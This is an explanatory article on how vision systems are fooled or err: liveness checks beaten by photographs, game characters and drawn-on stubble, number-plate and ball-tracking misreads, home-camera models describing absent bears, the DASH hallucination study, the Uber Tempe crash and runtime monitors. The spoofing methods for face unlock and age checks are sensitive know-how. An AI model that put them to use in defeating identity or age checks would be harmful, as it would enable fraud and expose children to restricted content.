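A street camera can't prompt a passer-by to blink, and it has no screen close enough to light anyone's face. Infrared light from a lamp spreads out as it travels, so a face 20 metres away receives 2,500 times less of it than a face at 40 centimetres.

Distance also removes most of the detail. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a face 15 centimetres wide covers 375 pixels at arm's length and about 7 at 20 metres. A lens with six times the focal length would raise that to 45, which may be enough to recognise someone but leaves little chance of seeing the dots in a print.

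Stereo cameras have the same problem. Suppose the tip of the nose is 10 centimetres nearer than the ears. With two cameras 12 centimetres apart and the shorter lens, the difference in disparity between nose and ears is 60 pixels when the nose is 40 centimetres away. At 20 metres it is 0.03 pixels, or 0.18 with the longer lens. Matching errors of half a pixel would hide either difference. At this range, most of the useful evidence is around the face. Stereo might still show that the face is part of a panel several metres wide on the side of a bus, because the panel is much larger than the nose.

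The remaining option is passive software, which Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, describe as working only from captured images, often without the person's awareness. Their test images, however, showed a single cooperative person, roughly centred and looking at a fixed camera with a neutral expression. Good results on such images are weak evidence of how well the software would work on a face in a moving crowd.

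### Attacks accepted and genuine users rejected

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard that covers testing, defines two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

In NIST's test, each algorithm gave an image a score from −1, meaning certainly genuine, to +1, meaning certainly an attack. If the system rejects every image that scores at or above a threshold T, then

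APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T ÷ all attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine images scoring T or more ÷ all genuine images

In this example with invented scores, ten genuine users score −0.9, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and ten attacks score −0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The last two columns show the resulting rates applied to a service with 10,000 genuine customers and 20 attackers a day.

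| Threshold | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Attackers let in per day | Customers turned away per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 10% | 4 | 1,000 |
| −0.20 | 10% | 30% | 2 | 3,000 |
| −0.45 | 0% | 40% | 0 | 4,000 |

No threshold gets both rates to zero, because some live faces look more like attacks than some attacks do. Only a check that better separates live faces from attacks can reduce both errors together. Moving from the second row to the third would stop two more attackers and turn away 2,000 more customers. A bank might accept that if each fraud were very expensive, but a gym probably wouldn't.

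If a system lets customers retry after a failed check, attackers can retry too. At a threshold of 0.25, an attacker has a 20% chance of success with one attempt and a 49% chance with three independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a photograph that fails once will often fail again, but a published error rate for single attempts can still understate the risk if the system allows unlimited attempts.

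A camera that fines pedestrians could reasonably use a much stricter setting than a phone. Mistaking a picture for a live face means accusing somebody who wasn't there, which is worse than letting one jaywalker go by rejecting a live face.

### NIST's test of software-only checks

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers, who submitted them in January and February 2023. They ran the algorithms on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images that the developers had never seen. The attacks fell into nine types, all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. The test excluded checks that ask the person to move or that use extra sensors. It also excluded *injection attacks*, in which someone feeds a false image into the software without using the camera.

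All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, where an attacker poses as someone else. For each one, NIST adjusted the threshold until the algorithm rejected 1% of genuine images, then counted the attacks it missed. This setting suits an automatic border gate, where most travellers are honest and queues need to be short. NIST also did the reverse, limiting missed attacks to 1% and counting the genuine images rejected, which is closer to what a bank would want. It named only the attack types that several developers' algorithms detected well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to specific attacks.

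| Type of impersonation attack | Attacks missed by the best algorithm, with 1% of genuine images rejected | Attacks missed by the tenth best | Genuine images rejected by the best algorithm, with 1% of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
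| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 20% |

Four algorithms caught all 1,417 photographs and screens in the first row. If the trials were independent, zero misses would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.2%, but the result is impressive for software that had only a single image to work from. Most of the other algorithms did far worse. To catch 99% of these attacks, the middle-ranked algorithm would have had to reject 14% of genuine images.

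The second row is the most useful for understanding bus adverts. NIST used the same number of images, but zoomed in so that the edges of the photograph and the hands holding it were out of view. One of CyberLink's algorithms missed 1.6% of the ordinary images and 60% of the zoomed ones. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed 0% and 22%. These algorithms evidently relied on the surroundings as much as on the printed face. Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for every algorithm, but their full results include a few that improved, such as one from PXL Vision that went from 37% to 19%. A face system that crops an image tightly before checking it may discard the best evidence that the face is a picture.

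The CyberLink algorithm that did badly on zoomed photographs was the best of all 82 on types 4 and 7 at the border-gate setting. A buyer who chose it for those results would have had poor protection against close-up photographs. When NIST added together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combined score outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

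Some algorithms did much better with video than with still images. One from Kasikorn Labs, when set to miss at most 1% of attacks, rejected 19% of genuine still images but only 2% of the matching videos. Another, from Kakao Brain, did slightly worse with video at the border-gate setting. NIST had only 79 impersonation videos, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

A few of the worst-looking results are partly due to how NIST set the thresholds. One algorithm from FacePhi missed every photograph when NIST allowed it to reject 1% of genuine images. When NIST instead limited its misses to 1%, it rejected only 1.1% of genuine images. It had probably given many images nearly identical scores, so a tiny change in the threshold reclassified all of them.

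In slides from April 2025, Grother described a plan to restart the evaluation late that year with new images and more attention to genuine users. NIST doesn't appear to have published results from a restarted evaluation. Its submission rules list five kinds of face software that developers can enter every four months, and liveness checks aren't among them.

### Whole systems, and genuine users in the dark

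More recently, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial liveness checks with real volunteers and phones. In an earlier round, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system misclassified 88% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

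The next round, whose results appeared in 2026, covered 6 active and 12 passive checks. The best, an active check according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, accepted none of the attacks. Performance again varied widely, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* calls the state of the art in liveness checks "far worse than matching". In a separate test of matching selfies to identity documents, only 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements.

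A check can also fail by rejecting a genuine user. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured this with 634 paid volunteers and nine commercial passive checks. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The volunteers took pictures on an iPhone 14, a Pixel 7 and a Galaxy S22, and the researchers set a 3% limit on the rejection rate for whichever phone had the highest rate.

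| Conditions | Systems within the 3% limit | Average share of genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Office-level light, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 14% |

One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using the iPhone and 4% of those using the Galaxy. Another rejected 44% of Galaxy users even in office light. A few bad systems raise the averages, and the researchers estimate that a typical system would reject 1.4% of users in office light and 5.4% in low light.

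The effect of the automatic app is harder to interpret, because those pictures also had warmer lighting and different cropping. More importantly, Howard and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the systems accepted, so a check that rejects almost no one might be excellent or merely lenient. The results do show that a system its vendor set to reject 1% of real people may reject more than that in a dark bedroom.

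### Phones that open to a photograph

In 2019, the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond reported that a photograph of the owner unlocked 42 of the 110 phones tested, or 38%. None of the iPhones could be unlocked this way, according to The Star's *It's easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition, test finds* (2019). The total counted regional and dual-SIM versions of the same model separately, according to Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019), so the number of distinct models was smaller.

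TechSpot's *Photos unlock 40% of Android phones with face recognition* reports that three LG models, the G7, V35 and V40, rejected a photograph on their strictest setting but unlocked for it on a lower one. LG may have offered the lower setting because a stricter threshold also rejects the phone's owner more often. Someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would be wrongly rejected about once every two days at an error rate of 1%, and five times a day at 10%.

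Between October 2022 and early 2026, Which? tested 208 phones, and a printed photograph fooled 133 of them (64%). Speight gives annual failure rates of 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. In July 2026, Consumentenbond reported that a photograph unlocked 92 of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale. That is 69%, up from 43% three years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026).

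These figures don't show that phones in general have become less secure. Each organisation chose which models to test, and the mix of cheap and expensive ones may have changed. Consumentenbond worked with partners abroad in 2019, and if it still does, the Dutch and British results may overlap. The percentages also count phones, not attempts, and a phone that unlocks once in twenty tries is safer than one that unlocks every time. Still, if a basic check against photographs had become standard after 2019, failure rates above 60% would be very hard to explain. Individual brands didn't reliably improve either. Every OnePlus phone passed in 2019, but Which? lists six newer OnePlus models that a photograph can unlock.

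Most of the phones that fail use an ordinary front camera with no depth sensor. Software can also remedy this. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 rely on a flat image too, but their machine learning meets Android's Class 3, the standard required for banking and payments. That fits NIST's finding that the best software detects nearly all photographs. Samsung's Galaxy S25 range failed the Which? test and its S26 range passed, but Which? doesn't explain what Samsung changed.

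Makers mostly replied that face unlock is a convenience and that owners have safer options.

- Fairphone said its system belongs to Android's Class 1, which Android blocks from financial apps, and that it would review its warnings.
- Honor agreed that photographs, videos or silicone masks can trick flat-image systems. It recommended its Pro models, which measure depth, for anything sensitive.
- Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern, and said its phones demand one after a restart or four idle hours.
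- OnePlus said users must read a statement about the risks before they can turn the feature on.

Nothing and Oppo didn't comment.

Which? disputes that these warnings are good enough and wants a prominent notice during setup that explicitly mentions photographs and people who look like the owner. Motorola and OnePlus had released 27 vulnerable models without one since October 2022, while Xiaomi had given an adequate warning on 26. The disagreement is partly about what an unlocked phone exposes. Most British banking apps ask for a fingerprint or PIN when a phone's face unlock is weak, which supports the makers' argument. But a thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages and email, and use the email account to reset passwords elsewhere. A warning also does nothing for an owner who ignores it, whereas the fix in the Galaxy S26 requires no action from the owner.

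### Parcel lockers and age checks

In October 2019, primary school pupils in Jiaxing, in eastern China, found during a science project that a printed photograph of a parent's face could open a parcel locker run by Hive Box. The company said that collecting parcels by face was still on trial, and withdrew the feature. Customers could still use a code. The pupils' demonstration shows that Hive Box released the feature to the public before it could reject a photograph, which is one of the easiest attacks to test for. It doesn't show how many lockers had the weakness or whether anyone had stolen a parcel that way.

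Fake faces are a harder problem for online age checks than for phone locks, because many age checks estimate a user's age from a selfie without trying to establish who the user is. A thief with a stolen phone needs a picture of its owner, but a child facing an age check can use any face that looks adult. With no stored image to match, these systems rely entirely on the liveness check to detect that the face isn't a live person's.

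Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring age checks for some online content in July 2025. Within days, users of the chat service Discord showed that its face check would accept a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, modelled on the actor Norman Reedus. The check required a facial movement, which would have stopped a printed photograph, but the player could change the realistic character's expression. A depth sensor would have detected the flat screen, but a website that has to work on any laptop or cheap phone can't require one.

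In January 2026, the games platform Roblox began requiring users worldwide to complete an age check before using chat. Users soon posted videos that appeared to show the check accepting a photograph of the late singer Kurt Cobain as an adult. In another video, a boy drew stubble and wrinkles on his face and received an adult rating. Videos of failed attempts attract less attention, so these don't show how often such tricks worked. Unlike the photograph, the boy was a live person in front of the camera, and the error was in estimating his age.

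Roblox acknowledged another kind of mistake, in which parents completed the check for their children and the system recorded the children as adults. Roblox said it was working on a solution. In those cases the face was live and the age estimate may well have been right, but the face was the parent's. To catch this, the platform would have to compare the face with later selfies from the same account, which means storing biometric data about children.

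## Real objects and people taken for something else

Many vision errors occur when software misclassifies a real person or object, as when it rated the boy with drawn-on stubble as an adult. Liveness checks and depth sensors do little to prevent these errors.

People avoid most of these errors by looking at the setting. A pale round shape on a pair of shoulders is a head, even if a blurred crop of it could look like a ball. A detector can use the surroundings too, but, as with posters, training often does little to make it do so. Some systems also discard the setting by design, for instance by passing on a line of text without the picture it came from.

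### A shirt read as a number plate

In 2021, David and Paula Knight of Dorking, Surrey, received a £60 fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath. ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021) gives the date of the offence as 29 July, when neither was in the city. According to The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top*, the council's photograph showed a woman walking along the bus lane, with no vehicle in the picture. Her shirt had the word KNITTER on the front, which resembles the number plate of the Knights' Volkswagen van, KN19 TER.

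| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | K | N | I | T | T | E | R |
| Number plate | K | N | 1 | 9 | T | E | R |

Five of the seven characters are identical, and a capital I looks much like a 1. PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* suggests that the strap of the woman's bag made the first T look like a 9. The council didn't confirm this, telling ITV News only that it had withdrawn the notice as soon as it learned of the problem.

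Software that reads number plates typically finds a patch of high-contrast characters, chooses the most likely letter or digit for each, and looks up the result in a register of vehicles. It may also use the standard format of British plates, which is two letters, two digits and three letters. If a muddy third character could be an I or a 1, the software reads it as a 1 because the format requires a digit there. The same rule would have made the software read letters in the middle of an English word on the shirt as digits.

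Checking the register should rule out most stray text. The format allows about 1.2 billion combinations, so if 40 million were in use, a random one would belong to a real vehicle only about 3% of the time. But a slogan printed on clothes is more likely to match than random text, because drivers pay extra for plates that look like names or words. Paula Knight bought hers because her husband's friends call him Knighter, according to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021).

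None of these steps requires a vehicle. If the software doesn't separately check for one, any text that resembles a registered plate can lead to a fine, whether it is on a shirt, a shop sign or a cardboard box. A vehicle detector would have rejected the woman, and even if it missed one vehicle in a hundred, the council would lose only about 1% of its valid fines. The software could also compare the picture with the register, which would have listed a Volkswagen. Text on the side of a van would still be a problem, so the software would also need to check that the characters were where a plate belongs.

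A glance at the photograph would also have revealed the mistake. The council employee who took Paula Knight's call reportedly began to reprimand her for using the bus lane, then looked at the picture and burst out laughing. The couple concluded that nobody had looked at it before. By then the fine had risen to £90 because they hadn't paid within 30 days. Other councils say that staff check the images. Under City of Wolverhampton Council's *bus lane enforcement scheme*, for example, authorised staff assess the footage of each recorded offence.

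Bath & North East Somerset Council has since announced, in *Camera enforcement for existing traffic restrictions* (2026), that Bath's number-plate cameras would also enforce bans on several turns and a weight limit for commercial vehicles from 24 August. The weight limit doesn't apply to every vehicle, so enforcing it requires some information about the vehicle as well as its plate.

### A linesman's head and a low moon

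On 24 October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match against Ayr United using an automatic Pixellot camera. The camera was supposed to follow the ball, but it repeatedly turned to a linesman's bald head. PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee’s Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020) reproduces a viewer's post from that day. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* reports that viewers missed some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal.

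It is unclear how often this happened. One fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". Neither account is neutral, since the fan was angry and the league had chosen the camera.

Pixellot blamed the head's resemblance to the yellow ball. It also said that the camera angle made the head seem to be inside the pitch, according to a report in The Verge quoted in *AI's Confusion Over a Bald Head* (Forziati, 2020). This suggests that the software had a sensible rule, to ignore anything off the pitch, and that the rule failed because of the linesman's height.

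To place an object on the pitch from one camera, software can assume that it is on the ground. If the camera is at height H, and a head at height h is a horizontal distance D away, the line from the camera through the head meets the ground at a distance of

D × H / (H − h)

If the software assumes that the ball is on the grass, a camera 10 metres up would make a head 1.75 metres above the ground and 20 metres away look like a ball 24.2 metres away. The linesman was on the same side as the main stand. If the camera was there too, a man standing just outside the touchline would have had his head placed about 4 metres inside it. The assumption is also wrong when the ball is in the air, so the software can't simply reject everything that isn't on the grass.

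Movement might not have helped much in telling the linesman's head from the ball, since a linesman runs up and down the touchline to keep level with play. Checking for shoulders just below the supposed ball would have been more useful. Pixellot said it fixed the error soon after the match, but the published accounts contain no explanation of the fix.

In July 2021, a Tesla driver posted a video in which his car repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light and slowed down on a highway. He said the slowing was noticeable but not severe, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reports that another owner replied with a similar video, and that others had seen their cars mistake the sun for a red light and a Burger King sign for a stop sign.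 The traffic-light feature was still in beta, and owners had to turn it on themselves.

Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is understandable in a single frame, because the moon looks about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre signal lens 33 metres away. A few frames are enough to tell them apart. After the car drives another 20 metres, which takes less than a second at highway speed, a real lens would look two and a half times as wide, while the moon would look the same.

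That test would also help with another case in the same article, in which a Tesla reacted to a lorry carrying traffic lights. The label "traffic light" was correct, but the lights were cargo. If the lorry travels at the same speed as the car behind it, its lights stay the same size in the car's view, as the moon does. A rule that ignored lights of constant size would handle both the moon and the lorry's lights, provided that it applied only while the car was moving, because a car stopped at a junction also sees a real red light at a constant size.

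Business Insider argues that it is safer for a Tesla to recognise too many traffic lights than too few. That is probably true at a junction, but less clearly so on a highway, where there may be no traffic lights.

### Home cameras that write sentences

Home security cameras used to send a generic alert when something moved. Some now send a description, such as the colour of a visitor's shirt and the model of the truck beside him. The software that writes these descriptions is generally a vision-language model. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times, describes some of the mistakes in these alerts.

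Kristi Buckley, in Houston, was at work when her Wyze camera reported that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. The same camera later reported a tornado because of a long, funnel-shaped reflection in her window. In Florida, Vanessa Soderstrom's Blink camera reported someone at her glass door, and she thought of a burglar. The camera had filmed her niece's reflection. It also described Soderstrom as a brown bear when she was sweeping in brown clothes.

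On Long Island, Tauf Chowdhury's Ring camera sent him a message that "a dark-colored bear is walking on the paved area". He doubted that it was a bear but worried that it might be a person, who could be about the same size. It was a raccoon, so the message had misled him about the animal's size even though he didn't believe it was a bear.

The video was good evidence that something dark was moving across the paving but poor evidence that it was a bear, and that sentence states both claims in the same way. A language model writes a sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the image and the words so far. Suppose that after "a dark-colored" it gives "bear" a probability of 0.40, "raccoon" 0.35 and "dog" 0.25. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "bear", just as it would if the probability were 0.99. The rest of the sentence then has to fit a bear. "A dark animal" would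 have been less informative but correct in all three cases.

Location also affects which animal is more likely. Suppose the dim image fits a bear three times as well as a raccoon, but raccoons visit the garden a thousand times as often. The odds are then more than 300 to 1 in favour of the raccoon. Chowdhury knew roughly which animals live near him, but a model that receives only the video lacks that information unless the company adds the location and trains the model to use it.

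Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with user feedback, and Ring says its descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. The story gives no error rate from either company and doesn't show that these cameras make more mistakes than older ones, which sent plenty of alerts for moths and shadows. But an owner can easily ignore "motion detected", whereas Buckley hurried out of her office when she read about the fire. Mistakes have greater consequences when software alerts the police, as happened when gun detectors mistook a bag of crisps and a clarinet for guns.

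A description can also be accurate but leave out an important detail. William Dickey, in Maine, tested his camera by looking into it while wearing a horror-film clown mask. The camera generated a description of a person standing on the porch and looking around, with no mention of the mask.

### Searching for objects that aren't there

Anecdotes can't show whether such errors are accidents or follow a pattern. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looked for patterns by asking vision-language models "Can you see a [named object] in this image?" about ordinary web images. It searched for groups of similar images in which the object was absent but the model answered "yes".

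They covered 380 kinds of object and began with 50 search queries for each. In one version, a language model wrote descriptions of scenes that might mislead a vision model without containing the object. In the other, an image generator produced pictures and the researchers adjusted its inputs to minimise

L = −ln p(yes) − ln(1 − p(object))

Here p(yes) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes", and p(object) is the confidence score of a separate object detector. To use invented numbers, an image that scores 0.9 for "yes" and 0.02 on the detector has a loss of 0.13. An image that contains the object might score 0.99 and 0.95, for a loss of 3.0. The second term therefore keeps the generator from drawing the object.

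The generated pictures served only as queries. For each one, the researchers retrieved 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. They discarded any image in which the detector found even weak signs of the object, and kept the rest only if the model still answered "yes". They then retrieved 50 near neighbours of each remaining image to see whether the error recurred. Across three models, this produced more than 19,000 groups containing about 950,000 images.

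Some groups of pictures show things usually found with the reported object. PaliGemma, a small Google model, reported a fireboat in pictures of police water cannons. It also reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. It may have learned that link from captions, since several American peaks and ridges are called Ptarmigan. Other groups are harder to explain. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT, another model, reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs and bare feet.

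The model makes the ptarmigan error because it relies too much on the setting, so these results complicate the idea that vision models ignore the setting. A mountainside does make a ptarmigan more likely. But a person uses the setting to decide what a visible thing is, whereas these models sometimes answered "yes" based on the setting alone.

Because the search was automatic, Augustin and colleagues checked 10 images for each object by hand. About 5% did contain the object and another 8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real. They ran the same check on POPE, an older test of the same ability. Of 137 PaliGemma answers scored as false reports on POPE, about a quarter were correct, because the annotators had missed the object.

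The researchers then built a harder test, DASH-B, from 1,341 images whose labels two people had confirmed. The table shows how often four models answered "no" when the object was absent.

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2 (8B) | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's POPE figure covers only the 77.5% of images for which it gave a valid reply. The DASH-B images are also deliberately difficult, since each had already misled two other models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. The low scores show that a model can score 97% on an ordinary test and still usually fail on whole categories of image, not that PaliGemma 2 is wrong about most photographs. The ordinary test score is of little use to someone whose camera points at one of those categories all day.

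The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers asked PaliGemma 11 versions of it about images that had misled the model with the original wording. On average it still answered "yes" 72% of the time, but it did so only 31% of the time when asked "Is [the object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had selected images that misled the model with one particular wording. But the two LLaVA-NeXT models, tested on images selected in the same way, still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. Training had evidently made PaliGemma less prone to this error when the question was worded in a familiar way.

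A model can also score well by rarely answering "yes". Among three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differed only in their language component, the version that most often reported absent objects also correctly identified the largest share of objects that were present (87%, compared with 83% and 81%). Training PaliGemma on the DASH images raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%, and it became better at recognising both when objects were present and when they were absent. Its scores for captions and general questions fell slightly.

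The models in the study date from about 2024, and current ones may do better. DASH also tested yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't measure how often a home camera's written descriptions include a bear that isn't there. But it shows that similar pictures can repeatedly trigger the same false report, much as Buckley's camera kept reporting the same fire.

### A pedestrian with a changing label

A wrong label can also hide a danger. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

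The car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. She was walking from the central reservation, which was on the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
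| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label affected the predicted path in two ways. The software gave most classes a typical goal, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to work out its movement, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

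If the woman walked at 1.4 metres per second, she was 3.6 metres, or about one lane, to the side of the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the car hit her. Two earlier positions would have been enough to measure her speed and predict that she would reach the car's path in 2.6 seconds. Without them, the software treated her as a new bicycle standing still in the next lane. A tenth of a second later, it had some position history again, but it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane instead of across it.

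According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. That label might not have solved the problem by itself, since the software assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had kept the same label for long enough. As with the ptarmigan, the software relied too much on what usually happens in a place. To avoid her, it needed only to detect that something solid was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

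At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the human operator took over, but it didn't warn her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

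The speeds in the NTSB's table can be used to estimate how much each delay mattered. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then would have left enough room. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph (56 km/h).

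The pause mattered more when combined with those limits. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Had it braked at that rate immediately, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, it suggests that a simpler system that didn't need to plan a route could have prevented the death.

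The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency says Uber's weak safety practices, including poor supervision of its operators, also contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

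After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, so it could still measure a woman's path across the road if her label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

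## Monitors that try to notice an unfamiliar scene

The software in Uber's test car changed its label for the woman several times in about four seconds. A separate program, called a *runtime monitor*, could have treated those changes as a sign that the software couldn't reliably identify what it was tracking. A runtime monitor runs beside the main model and flags inputs the model may mishandle. Liveness checks and GhostBusters are monitors for particular known tricks. General-purpose monitors are harder to build because their designers don't know in advance what will go wrong.

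*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. Some check whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers specified, such as an aircraft's angle and distance on approach to a runway. Others examine the image before the model processes it, and the rest examine the model's internal values or answers. The researchers built one of each for software that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their image check measures brightness, saturation, the number of edges and how varied the pixels are, and flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. That could detect fog or a faulty camera, but a street with a bus advert would probably be ordinary on all four measures.

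Monitors also reject some correct answers. Suppose a model is right about 980 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 15 of the 20 errors along with 98 correct answers. Dario and colleagues call the 15 rejected errors the *safety gain*, the five remaining errors the *residual hazard* and the 98 rejected correct answers the *availability cost*. The availability cost matters for an aircraft or a car because the system still has to do something when the monitor rejects its answer.

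### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest monitor rejects any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold. Softmax scores are poorly suited to this, since the horse in the earlier example scored as high as the real pedestrian. The *energy score* depends on the size of the raw scores as well as the differences between them:

E = −ln[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The raw scores in that example give the pedestrian an energy of −9.1 and the horse an energy of −2.1, so a threshold between the two separates them. The threshold may not help with a poster, because a poster's raw scores can be as high as a real pedestrian's.

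Another approach measures how far an image is from familiar ones in the model's *feature space*, where each image is a list of numbers, or embedding. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give a simple version. If e is the embedding of the new scene and e_i is the embedding of stored normal scene i, the anomaly score is

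s(e) = −max over i of (e · e_i) / (‖e‖ ‖e_i‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, and the score depends only on the most similar stored scene. A score of −1 means a stored embedding points in the same direction as the new scene's, and higher scores mean less familiar scenes. To set the threshold, the researchers score each stored scene against all the others and choose a value that, for example, 95% of them don't exceed. By design, about 5% of normal scenes will then trigger an alarm.

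In an invented example with two dimensions, the stored street scenes have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, 0.28). Scored against the other two, the scenes get −0.96, −0.96 and −0.936 respectively. With so few scenes, the threshold can be the highest of these scores, −0.936.

| New scene | Embedding | Highest similarity | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with a woman's portrait on a bus | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 | −0.99 | No |
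| Street with an elephant | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.28 | Yes |

The bus scene passes as familiar because streets, buses and women's faces all appear in normal scenes. The advert may even make the scene look more typical by adding a face to a street that would otherwise have none.

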